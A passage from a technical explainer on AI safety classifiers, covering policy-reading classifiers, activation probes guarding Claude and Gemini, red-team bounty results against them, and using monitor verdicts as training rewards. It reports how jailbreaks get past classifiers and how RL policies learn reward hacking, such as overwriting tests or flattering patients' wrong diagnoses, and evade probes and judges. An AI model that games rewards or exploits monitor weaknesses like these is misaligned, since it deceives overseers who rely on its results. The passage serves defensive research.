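They are open versions of an approach that OpenAI first used in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by reinforcement learning on many labelling tasks, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. This method also needs labelled data, but the model learns from it how to apply policies in general. The health service could add a sentence about confirming wrong diagnoses to its policy and use the new version immediately.

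| Method | When the policy changes | What a reader can inspect | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Relabel and retrain | Categories and labels | Which rule it inferred from the labels |
| Constitution | Edit, regenerate and retrain | Rules and synthetic examples | What it learned from the examples |
| Policy as input | Edit the text | The policy and the reasoning | Whether it applied the policy correctly |

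Safety reasoning takes a lot of compute, up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches. In some domains, small classifiers first select what Safety Reasoner will review.

The reasoning is also imperfect evidence of how the model reached its verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy supplied. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the reasoning, which removes one reason for it to become misleading but does not make it faithful.

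In OpenAI's internal test, a model had to classify each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger safeguard model did so 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the models they were fine-tuned from. Safety Reasoner reached 52.2%.

### Rules that the classifier misapplies

How often does a policy-reading classifier get the rules wrong? Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested this with 1,000 conversations. A model had to name every rule that a conversation broke, and the figures show how often it got the whole set exactly right, in per cent:

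| Policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 independent rules | 54.0 | 38.6 | 46.5 |
| About 29 rules, some with exceptions or conditions | 35.3 | 2.0 | 42.3 |
| About 33 rules built on invented concepts | 12.9 | 0.2 | 8.0 |

This measure is strict, since a model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 94% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right only 37% of the time. Some mismatches may also come from errors in the reference labels, which language models set by majority vote. Human experts agreed with those labels in just over 90% of the cases they reviewed.

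Length alone can't explain the drop to 2.0%, because 94% accuracy on each of 29 rules would still give 17%. When the experimenters placed the relevant exceptions and conditions beside each rule (last column), the safeguard model recovered to 42.3%. It seems able to apply an exception it is shown, but not to find the right one in a long policy. Developers could write policies with fewer cross-references, or check each rule separately, which would require many more verdicts.

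A common error with simple rules, even for GPT-5.5, was to match words alone and so treat a claim that the chatbot had quoted or denied as the chatbot's own. Answer B has to mention the patient's diagnosis to reject it, so a classifier with this weakness could flag B for confirming the diagnosis.

A classifier can also reach the right verdict without using the policy. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B, a classifier trained to read policies, switched to "safe" in 36% of cases. The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B switched in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. Reordering the rules, which should not change the verdict, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

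Li and colleagues conclude that the specialised training weakened DynaGuard's ability to follow a policy. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't establish the cause, but DynaGuard evidently relied on some general notion of harm. If an operator relaxed a rule, the classifier might keep enforcing it. Anyone who can edit the policy can test for this by deleting a rule and checking whether the classifier still enforces it. Llama Guard was trained on a similar task.

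### Comparing the methods

The newest comparison comes from Capital One. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, tested classifiers on five public benchmarks and on policies from 20 categories that they had kept out of their own model's training. The scores are F1, here the harmonic mean of recall and the share of flags that are right:

| Classifier | Public benchmarks | Unseen policies | Seconds per input |
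|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 74.8 | 73.7 | 0.8 |
| WildGuard, 7B (fixed list of harms) | 78.9 | 77.5 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard, 8B, no reasoning | 84.0 | 79.6 | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 91.2 | 86.7 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 82.8 | 77.7 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 4, 26B (general-purpose) | 90.6 | 88.8 | 3.9 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning when needed | 90.8 | 88.2 | 7.5 |

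gpt-oss-safeguard scored well above the classifiers with a fixed list of harms, even on the public benchmarks, but took six to ten times as long at its lowest effort. More reasoning made it worse, although on *SafePyramid*'s complicated policies more reasoning helped GPT-5.5. Gemma 4, which has no special safety fine-tuning, did about as well as the best specialised models. Kazemi Rad and colleagues built both AdaGuard and the test of unseen policies, so the results for their own model need independent confirmation.

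Classifiers with different lists of harms are hard to compare, as *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) notes. For example, Llama Guard loses points whenever a benchmark counts something as harmful that Llama Guard's categories allow.

F1 also depends heavily on how common harmful requests are in the test. The classifier in the base-rate example would score 0.97 on a benchmark where half the requests are harmful, but 0.02 on its real traffic. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Llama Guard 3 and 4 trailed on mixed benchmarks but avoided the over-refusal that affected WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, classifying 94.8% and 93.2% of prompts correctly in a test for it. Llama Guard may therefore be more useful than its F1 suggests where nearly all requests are harmless.

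None of these comparisons includes Constitutional Classifiers. The closest evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who compared their fine-tuned classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a classifier in three ways: with instructions alone, with written reasoning, or with 32 examples. The fine-tuned classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than any of the three prompted versions, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. But the prompted model had no special training in applying policies, so gpt-oss-safeguard might have done better. Still, OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks.

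## Classifiers that read the guarded model's activations

A text classifier has to process a conversation from the beginning, even though the model it guards has already processed it. A probe avoids most of this repeated work by using activations the guarded model, called its host, has already computed.

### From activations to a probability

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and turns the total into a probability:

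$$z_t=\langle v,h_t\rangle+b,\qquad p_t=\sigma(z_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$ and $v$ is the list of weights, also called the probe's direction. Suppose a tiny host has activations of 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0 at some token, and the probe's weights are 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, with $b=-1$. The score is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 65%.

A scalar reward model also ends in a dot product, but its developers usually train the underlying network too. Developers training a probe adjust only $v$ and $b$ and leave the host unchanged. The probe can therefore use only information that a weighted sum can extract from the host's existing activations.

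*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., Anthropic, January 2026) calculates how much computation a probe needs. If the guarded model has 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, a probe on every layer has about 188,000 weights and needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

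### One verdict from many tokens

A probe can score every token, but an operator needs one verdict on the whole prompt. Averaging the scores works badly when the dangerous part is short. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −3. The average is −2.92, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%, so the probe misses the dangerous passage. An exponential moving average of the probabilities works better. At each token, the new average is half the token's probability plus half the previous average, and the highest value reached determines the verdict. After the ten dangerous tokens, the average is about 99%, however long the rest of the prompt is.

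In an Anthropic study of 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared these methods using about 70,000 synthetic training prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The baselines were separate classifiers of several sizes:

| Monitor | Cost, as a share of the host's | Detected attacks about as well as |
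|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Separate classifiers costing 2% to 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Separate classifiers costing 2% to 9% |
| Retrained copy of the host's last layer | 4.25% | A separate classifier costing 25% |

The added question is whether the text contains harmful biological information, and the probe reads the host's activations at the end of the question. This takes more compute because the host has to process the question. Most of the compute figures for the new methods are only illustrative because Anthropic withheld the host's architecture for commercial reasons.

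Retraining more than one layer brought no clear improvement. On data like the training set, the retrained layer had a much higher loss than separate classifiers that detected attacks equally well, so a developer choosing by that loss would have rejected it.

About 2,500 of the test prompts came from red-teamers who had attacked a different system and knew nothing about these probes. The study therefore shows that probes can recognise attacks aimed at another system. Cunningham and colleagues say the probes need adaptive red-teaming before real use.

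### Training on labels that cover a whole exchange

The 2025 probes judged only prompts. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also has to stop an answer while the guarded model is still generating it, so it needs a sensible score at every token. The labels don't provide token-level scores, because each label covers a whole prompt and answer.

Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson, and then one of them turns to making a weapon. Every token in that exchange is labelled "harmful", including those in the lesson. A loss that counts all tokens equally would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the lesson, because the same words appear once with each label.

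Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to avoid this. They first averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}z_{t-k}$$

If one token in a 16-token window scores 12 and the other fifteen score −3 each, the average is about −2.1, so a single odd word doesn't make the text look harmful. In their tests, much shorter or longer windows did worse.

They then weighted the loss at each position by the exponential of its averaged score:

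$$\mathcal L=\sum_t w_t\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BCE}}$ is the usual loss for a yes-or-no label $y$, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. They used $\tau=1$. For three positions with scores of −2, 0 and 3, the exponentials are 0.135, 1 and 20.086, which add up to 21.221. Dividing by this total gives the weights:

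| Averaged score | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.006 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.946 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Weighted total | | 0.09 | 2.92 |
| Plain average | | 0.96 | 1.29 |

If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is close to zero because the probe has already detected the harmful part. The −2 adds almost nothing to the loss, and it may well be the right score for the chemistry lesson. If the exchange is harmless, the 3 is a false alarm, and the weighting more than doubles the loss. This fits how an operator uses the probe, since one confident flag is enough to stop an answer.

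The weights are relative, so a probe that gives low scores at every position in a harmful exchange still has a high loss. If all three positions scored −2, each would get a weight of one third and the loss would be 2.13.

In Anthropic's comparison, the new loss worked better than the running maximum from Sharma and colleagues' text classifiers, whether the experimenters used the maximum from the start or phased it in.

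### How the probe compared with text classifiers

The researchers trained a probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers who had sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers' work had been used in training. They set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

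About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, fewer than against a very small text classifier and almost as few as against a larger one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes on fewer layers consistently did worse. The probe did worst with neither change to the training method, better with either one, and best with both. The true success rate could be higher, because the experimenters counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged the exchange at any point, even if some harmful text had already appeared.

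The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which a threshold set on ordinary conversations would not reveal.

The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Low correlation helps only when the probe is also accurate, and it was. Averaging its score with the Haiku classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than averaging the two text classifiers' scores, which takes more compute. The experimenters chose the weights for these averages on the test set, which inflates the results for all the combinations, but equal weights worked almost as well for the combination with the probe.

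Reward models in an ensemble tended to share errors when they were trained on the same data. The probe and the text classifiers were also trained on the same kind of data, but the probe apparently makes some different mistakes because it reads a different model's activations.

### From separate classifiers to a probe with escalation

Anthropic tested four complete systems. Participants in a bounty programme tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it draws answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

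One classifier reads the prompt and another reads the answer. An answer can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the request. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in this setup, four of which worked on all eight questions.

**Exchange classifier.** A single classifier reads the prompt and then reads the answer in that context, a batch of tokens at a time. Red-teamers found two high-risk vulnerabilities. One worked on all eight questions, and the person who found it reported spending 100 hours on it, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four above. Using the larger of the two models to read answers increased this system's compute by 50%.

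In a two-stage cascade, a classifier about a third of the size reads all the traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. The small classifier never refuses anything by itself, so many false alarms are acceptable.

**Probe with escalation.** A probe replaces the small classifier and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to the text classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the text classifier's. If the probe's score is 3 and the text classifier's is −1, the final score is 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 77%.

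The system with the probe uses about an eighth as much compute as the two-stage cascade. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe itself uses almost none, so its system uses about 0.055 units.

| System | Cost (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
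| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe with escalation | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

These figures come from the first version of the preprint. Its abstract claims a 40-fold reduction in compute, a refusal rate of 0.05% and more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, all for the system with the probe. Cunningham and colleagues repeat these numbers in the abstract in the conference proceedings, but their abstract on the conference's poster page claims a 5.4-fold reduction, a refusal rate of 0.036% and more than 560,000 queries. Those numbers match the two-stage cascade, so the poster page seems to describe a different system under nearly the same title.

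The 40-fold reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with separate classifiers, the system with the probe uses about 29 times less compute. Some of the saving came from newer base models and faster software, which had already cut the larger classifier's compute by a factor of three before the probe was added. The preprint compares the refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported, but its own version of the separate classifiers had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

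The compute figures are convincing, but the evidence that the probe improved robustness is weak. If the last system had been as vulnerable as the separate classifiers, red-teamers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, with a 12% chance of finding at most one. The evidence that reading the whole exchange improves robustness is stronger. Red-teamers found eight such vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries to the three systems that do this, less than half the rate for separate classifiers. This comparison is also imperfect, because the systems guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the bounty rules and half of the questions before testing the last two.

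Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on either cascade that worked on all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find such attacks on the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort, but the table doesn't count them. Successful attacks may make the host less useful. On a test of difficult science questions, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%.

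The probe system refused 0.050% of traffic and the two-stage cascade refused 0.036%, a difference of 1,400 refusals per 10 million requests. If one request in 100,000 is harmful and the probe system catches 95% of those, about 1 in 54 of its refusals correctly refuses a harmful request.

An attack that gets a low score from a cascade's first stage never reaches the stronger classifier, and fixed tests can miss this weakness. The 2025 study warned about this. On its fixed test set, though, adding a low-compute first stage sometimes gave better results than using the strong classifier alone, because the first stage cleared harmless prompts that the strong one would have flagged.

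### Longer prompts than the probe was trained on

Google DeepMind tried probes on a different problem, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using mostly short prompts. They then tested the probes on inputs that a deployed probe would receive, such as conversations that become malicious only after several turns and prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

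| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
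| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The first probe would have looked mediocre in an ordinary test on short prompts, which would have missed its almost complete failure on long ones. This failure comes from the dilution described earlier, on a much larger scale. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but if it was trained only on short prompts, hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens can still outweigh the few that matter.

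Taking the highest score instead creates the opposite problem, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a false spike. If each token has a one-in-ten-million chance of producing one, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.01% chance of setting off the probe, but one of 900,000 tokens has a chance of about 9%. The moving average in the table uses a maximum, and it flagged 13.6% of the long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

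The rolling attention probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It did nearly as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts, without needing that training, which cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory. But it improved only the handling of long prompts. It still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and 42% of a set of machine-written attacks, compared with 21% of the same set for prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash.

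These misses barely affect the overall score Kramár and colleagues used to choose their probe, because it weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting is sensible when attacks are rare, but it makes the rolling attention probe, with a weighted error of 2.6%, look closer to Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 2.0%, than it is on attacks.

They also built a cascade that uses a different rule from Anthropic's. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and only prompts with scores in between go to Gemini. The cascade sent fewer than 10% of prompts to Gemini and made fewer weighted errors than Gemini alone, though the error bars overlap. This rule saves more calls to the language model than Anthropic's, but it lets the probe classify a prompt as harmful without a second check.

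Work by Kramár and colleagues informed probes that Google now runs on Gemini for its users. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Flagging harmless biology

Anthropic's training method may contribute to the false alarms on science. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with *Constitutional Classifiers++*, argues that exponential weighting lets a few high-scoring tokens determine the outcome. Adding harmless scientific text to the training data had not solved the problem.

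Suppose a harmful exchange has eight windows, one scoring 4 and seven scoring −2. Under exponential weighting the loss is only 0.05, so training on this exchange barely changes the probe, even if the high-scoring window contains only the name of a pathogen. He et al. instead compute the loss from the average of the eight highest window scores. Here that average is −1.25 and the loss is 1.50, so training pushes the probe to use more evidence. For harmless exchanges, they also penalise uneven scores.

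They rebuilt the probes on open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. On biological and chemical material, their method improved detection by 35.55% over strong probes of the same kind at a false-positive rate of 1%. On general high-stakes conversations, which were about a tenth as long, it gained only 0.3 to 1.1 points over Anthropic's method and sometimes did worse than the best alternative.

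The method doesn't guarantee that the evidence is spread out. The windows overlap, so eight neighbouring ones cover as few as 23 tokens, and a single sentence full of technical terms could raise the scores of all eight.

### What the direction responds to

A linear probe is one of the simplest classifiers, but its weights are no easier to interpret than those of a reward model's head. Inspecting all 188,000 weights shows only which activations raise the score. A "harmfulness probe" is named for the labels it was trained on, but many other features could separate the same training texts, so the probe may be detecting one of those instead.

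In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show that a probe trained to detect harmful prompts can be detecting something else. They trained probes on the last layer of several open models to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless ones. The probes were above 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sets, but their accuracy fell as low as 0% on harmful prompts from other datasets. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original sets.

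To see what the probes had learned, the researchers kept the form of harmful prompts but replaced the content, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified these prompts as harmless only 8% to 37% of the time. When GPT-4o rephrased these requests, accuracy returned to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful dataset. They also responded to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained them, such as one about killing a Python process.

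The experiment used simple probes with narrow training data. Anthropic's training set includes harmless text on the same subjects as the harmful text, which should make phrasing and vocabulary less useful as shortcuts. The experiment shows that high accuracy and a linear form don't establish what a probe detects, but not that the deployed probes share this fault.

*Before the Last Token* (2026) measures how closely the signal a probe uses lines up with reference directions, each of which is the average difference in activations between two sets of prompts. In the activations visible to the probe, the difference between caught and missed jailbreaks had a cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.78 with a general direction for harmful prompts, but only 0.41 to 0.51 with a stricter direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones on sensitive subjects. A probe that relies mostly on the general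 direction would probably flag a good deal of harmless science. However, the reference directions are named after datasets, so they may not mean exactly what their names suggest.

Adding a question before reading the activations raises the same doubt about what a probe detects. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction to the user's message and trained probes on the activations at the end of that instruction, always testing on a dataset left out of training. Asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the probe's AUC on Llama by 3.8 points. Asking it to classify the message as "A" or "B", without explaining either letter, raised the AUC by 3.6 points. Naming the classes helped only at strict thresholds. David and Fomin, who work for a security company, do not claim that their probe reads actual harmfulness.

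### One host, and no outside copy

A text classifier can guard any model that produces text, but a probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations. Another model may represent the same information in a different direction or have a different number of activations.

Updating the same host can also make a probe's threshold unreliable. An update that added 1 to every score would leave the ranking of prompts, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but the old threshold would flag more harmless messages. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tests probes with fixed thresholds before and after the host is fine-tuned. For the same amount of fine-tuning, safety-oriented training shifted the error rates more than general training did. Developers may therefore have to recalibrate a probe after training its host to be safer.

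The shift isn't always large. When Qwen2.5-7B became a chat model, a fixed threshold's false-positive rate stayed within a factor of two, although earlier work had found that probes lost accuracy at most layers in the same step. He et al. found that probes trained on the original models reached an AUC of 98.85% on adversarially fine-tuned copies, but AUC doesn't measure whether a fixed threshold still works. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that studies usually test a probe on the model version they trained it for. Using the probe's score as a penalty while training the host adds another risk, because the host may learn to evade the probe.

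Retraining a probe is easy for the host's owner but may be impossible for anyone else. Anthropic's probe needed only about a quarter of the available exchanges, and more data did not improve it. But suppose the health service from the earlier examples rents its chatbot from a vendor and wants to flag answers that confirm a wrong diagnosis. It could train a text classifier on saved conversations, but not a probe, because the vendor's interface returns text without the activations.

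The same obstacle prevents outsiders from checking a vendor's probe. An auditor with a copy of a text classifier could rerun it on any conversation, but an auditor with a copy of the probe would also need the guarded model's weights to compute the activations. Other researchers can test the training method using He et al.'s versions on open models, but nobody outside Anthropic can use those versions to confirm a verdict by the probe that guards Claude.

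## Using a classifier's verdicts as a training signal

When a safety classifier filters a finished model's answers, each mistake lets through one harmful answer or blocks one harmless one, without changing the model. If developers use the same verdicts in the reward, a harmful answer that passes is rewarded, and training makes similar answers more common. The policy can thus learn to exploit the classifier's errors and evade monitoring.

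### Random errors and learnable errors

Suppose a checker gives 1 to the answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. It wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of the bad answers and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of the good ones, always at random. A good answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a bad one earns $\rho^+$, so a good answer is ahead by

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

If both error rates are 20%, $J$ is 0.6, and training still pushes the policy in the right direction, but only 60% as strongly as it would with a perfect checker. If $J$ is zero, the policy learns nothing from the verdicts, and if $J$ is negative, training makes the policy worse.

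*Checking the Checkers* collects evidence that policies can tolerate many random errors in their rewards. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the rewards were inverted for 40% of its training questions, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% were inverted, where $J$ is 0.4 and theory predicts only slower learning.

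Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimal numbers. A program knew every right answer, and the experimenters planted one kind of error at a time in the checker:

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, similar final level |
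| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Stopped improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite word | Stopped improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain programming term | Fell to almost zero |

Wrongful rejections did little lasting harm because the policy switched to another format and kept learning. Wrongful acceptances did more harm. By about step 50, the checker that allowed near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer. GRPO works by comparing the rewards for different answers to the same problem, so it provides no training signal when those rewards are all the same.

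The two words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. The policy could put the polite word before a sound calculation, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The programming term led the policy to replace the arithmetic with code that nobody ran, followed by an arbitrary number. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker.

The checker's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers. In one comparison, a checker that was more lenient on one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while a version that was equally lenient on both sides caused only a plateau, despite making strictly more errors.

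### Real monitors and simulated ones

Wong, Engels and Nanda tested realistic monitors in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in three environments and ran each setting with ten random seeds. Each environment has a loophole that lets the policy cheat:

- **Coding.** Tests grade the policy's program, but the policy can overwrite the tests.
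- **Medical chat.** An answer earns 1 if it agrees with a physician's reference answer. If it doesn't, it earns 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's mistaken suggestion.
- **Biographies.** The reward counts detail twice as heavily as correctness, so inventing facts pays.

The medical environment rewards a policy based on how it responds to a patient's suggested diagnosis, which is correct half the time. A policy that always agrees earns 1 when the suggestion is correct and 0.5 when it is wrong, averaging 0.75. A policy that ignores the suggestions has to be right more than 75% of the time to do better, and Qwen3-4B was initially right about 25% of the time.

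In the coding environment, the monitor was either a probe trained on other datasets about deception or a judge, Qwen3-235B, prompted with a general description of reward hacking. Each answer the monitor flagged had 3 subtracted from its reward. In most runs, the policy still ended up cheating. The policy trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, and the one trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both solved far fewer than a policy trained without the loophole.

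For comparison, the experiment also used simulated monitors, which returned the true labels with some flipped at random, so their errors had no pattern for the policy to learn. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat the real ones, although the probe had been 76% accurate before training and the judge 86%.

The payoffs show why a monitor with 90% accuracy can work. A program that compiles earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when cheating began to spread. The average rewards are then

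$$\text{cheating: } 3.5-0.9\times 3=0.8,\qquad \text{trying: } 0.35\times 3+0.5-0.1\times 3=1.25.$$

At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives an average payoff of 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for trying, so average payoffs can't explain that monitor's result. The real monitors were also easy to match, since most of the runs that used them ended in cheating.

The calculation can be made general. If honest attempts succeed with probability $p$ and each flag costs $w$, trying pays better when

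$$wJ>3(1-p),$$

where $J$ is now the share of cheating answers that the monitor flags minus the share of honest answers that it flags. With $w=3$, $J$ has to exceed the policy's failure rate, here 0.65. Before training, the probe flagged 51% of cheating answers and 9.6% of honest ones, a $J$ of 0.41. That is almost the same as the 0.40 of the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy, so the probe's lead in accuracy meant little.

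The judge's results are the better evidence that patterned errors are worse. Its $J$ was 0.64, close to the break-even point, yet it did no better than a simulated monitor with a $J$ of 0.40. In the first three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. A simulated monitor's accuracy can't fall, because the policy can't influence its errors.

### Penalising or discarding

A developer can subtract a fixed penalty when the monitor's score passes a threshold, subtract a graded penalty in proportion to the score, or discard flagged answers from the training step. Suppose the policy writes eight programs for one problem. Two are correct, three are wrong, and three cheat and get flagged. This is how far each reward lies from the group's average:

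| | Correct | Wrong | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold penalty of 3 | +2.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Discarding | +1.80 | −1.20 | No effect |

The penalty makes cheating less likely, whereas discarding an answer only withholds the reward. Wong and colleagues found that cheating took over in four of ten runs even when they used the true labels to decide which answers to discard. Those labels counted an answer as cheating only if it successfully overwrote the tests and did not solve the problem, so answers that overwrote the tests and also solved the problem stayed in training and earned the full reward.

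Discarding does have an advantage for probes, but not for judges. The researchers checked whether a probe was still reliable by comparing its scores for the same text before and after the host's training. Penalties made these scores drift, but discarding did not, although some runs with discarding still ended in cheating.

Setting the size of the penalty involves a similar compromise. The researchers divided the average penalty by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, before cheating emerged. Runs where this ratio was higher ended in cheating less often (a correlation of −0.65), but their probes drifted somewhat more. When penalties were light or infrequent, the policy still cheated. With a graded penalty worth twice the reward for a correct program, the policy broke down in 40% of runs and returned only incorrect answers.

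Lowering a monitor's threshold raises its recall, but also its false alarms. The probe's thresholds were supposed to flag 1%, 5% or 10% of honest text:

| Intended false-positive rate | Honest programs flagged | Cheating programs flagged | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 0.12 |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% | 0.48 |

The lowest threshold has the highest $J$, and Wong and colleagues recommend accepting many false alarms in exchange for high recall. But one run shows that this can be dangerous. At first, the probe flagged about 60% of answers, all of them honest. By step 400 it flagged almost none, and no cheating had appeared. However, its recall on a stored set of cheating programs had fallen from 89% to 48%, so it would have missed about half of any cheating that began later.

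### Better judges and easier problems

More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3-235B were almost equally accurate before training, at 85.2% and 85.7%, but a policy trained with GLM 5.1 as its monitor solved 19.4% of test problems, while one trained with Qwen3-235B solved 12.7%. This is another case in which scores on a fixed test set predicted little. Reasoning made Qwen3-235B more accurate by the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate.

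Switching to another judge after training may not reveal the problem. When Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. This fits a finding in *Checking the Checkers* that nine frontier judges together provide about as much information as two independent ones.

Easier training problems reduced cheating without any change to the monitor. The policy could initially solve about 20% of the standard problems, and every unmonitored run on them ended in cheating. On an easier set, where it could solve 49%, only 60% of unmonitored runs did. This is consistent with the inequality above, since a policy that succeeds more often has less to gain from cheating. Doubling the length of the runs on easy problems hardly changed the result, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the cheating.

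The researchers also trained a probe on cheating answers from three earlier unmonitored runs. The probe suppressed cheating in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones, but its scores drifted in the new ones. Few developers could let a large training run fail just to collect examples for a probe.

### Results in medicine and biography

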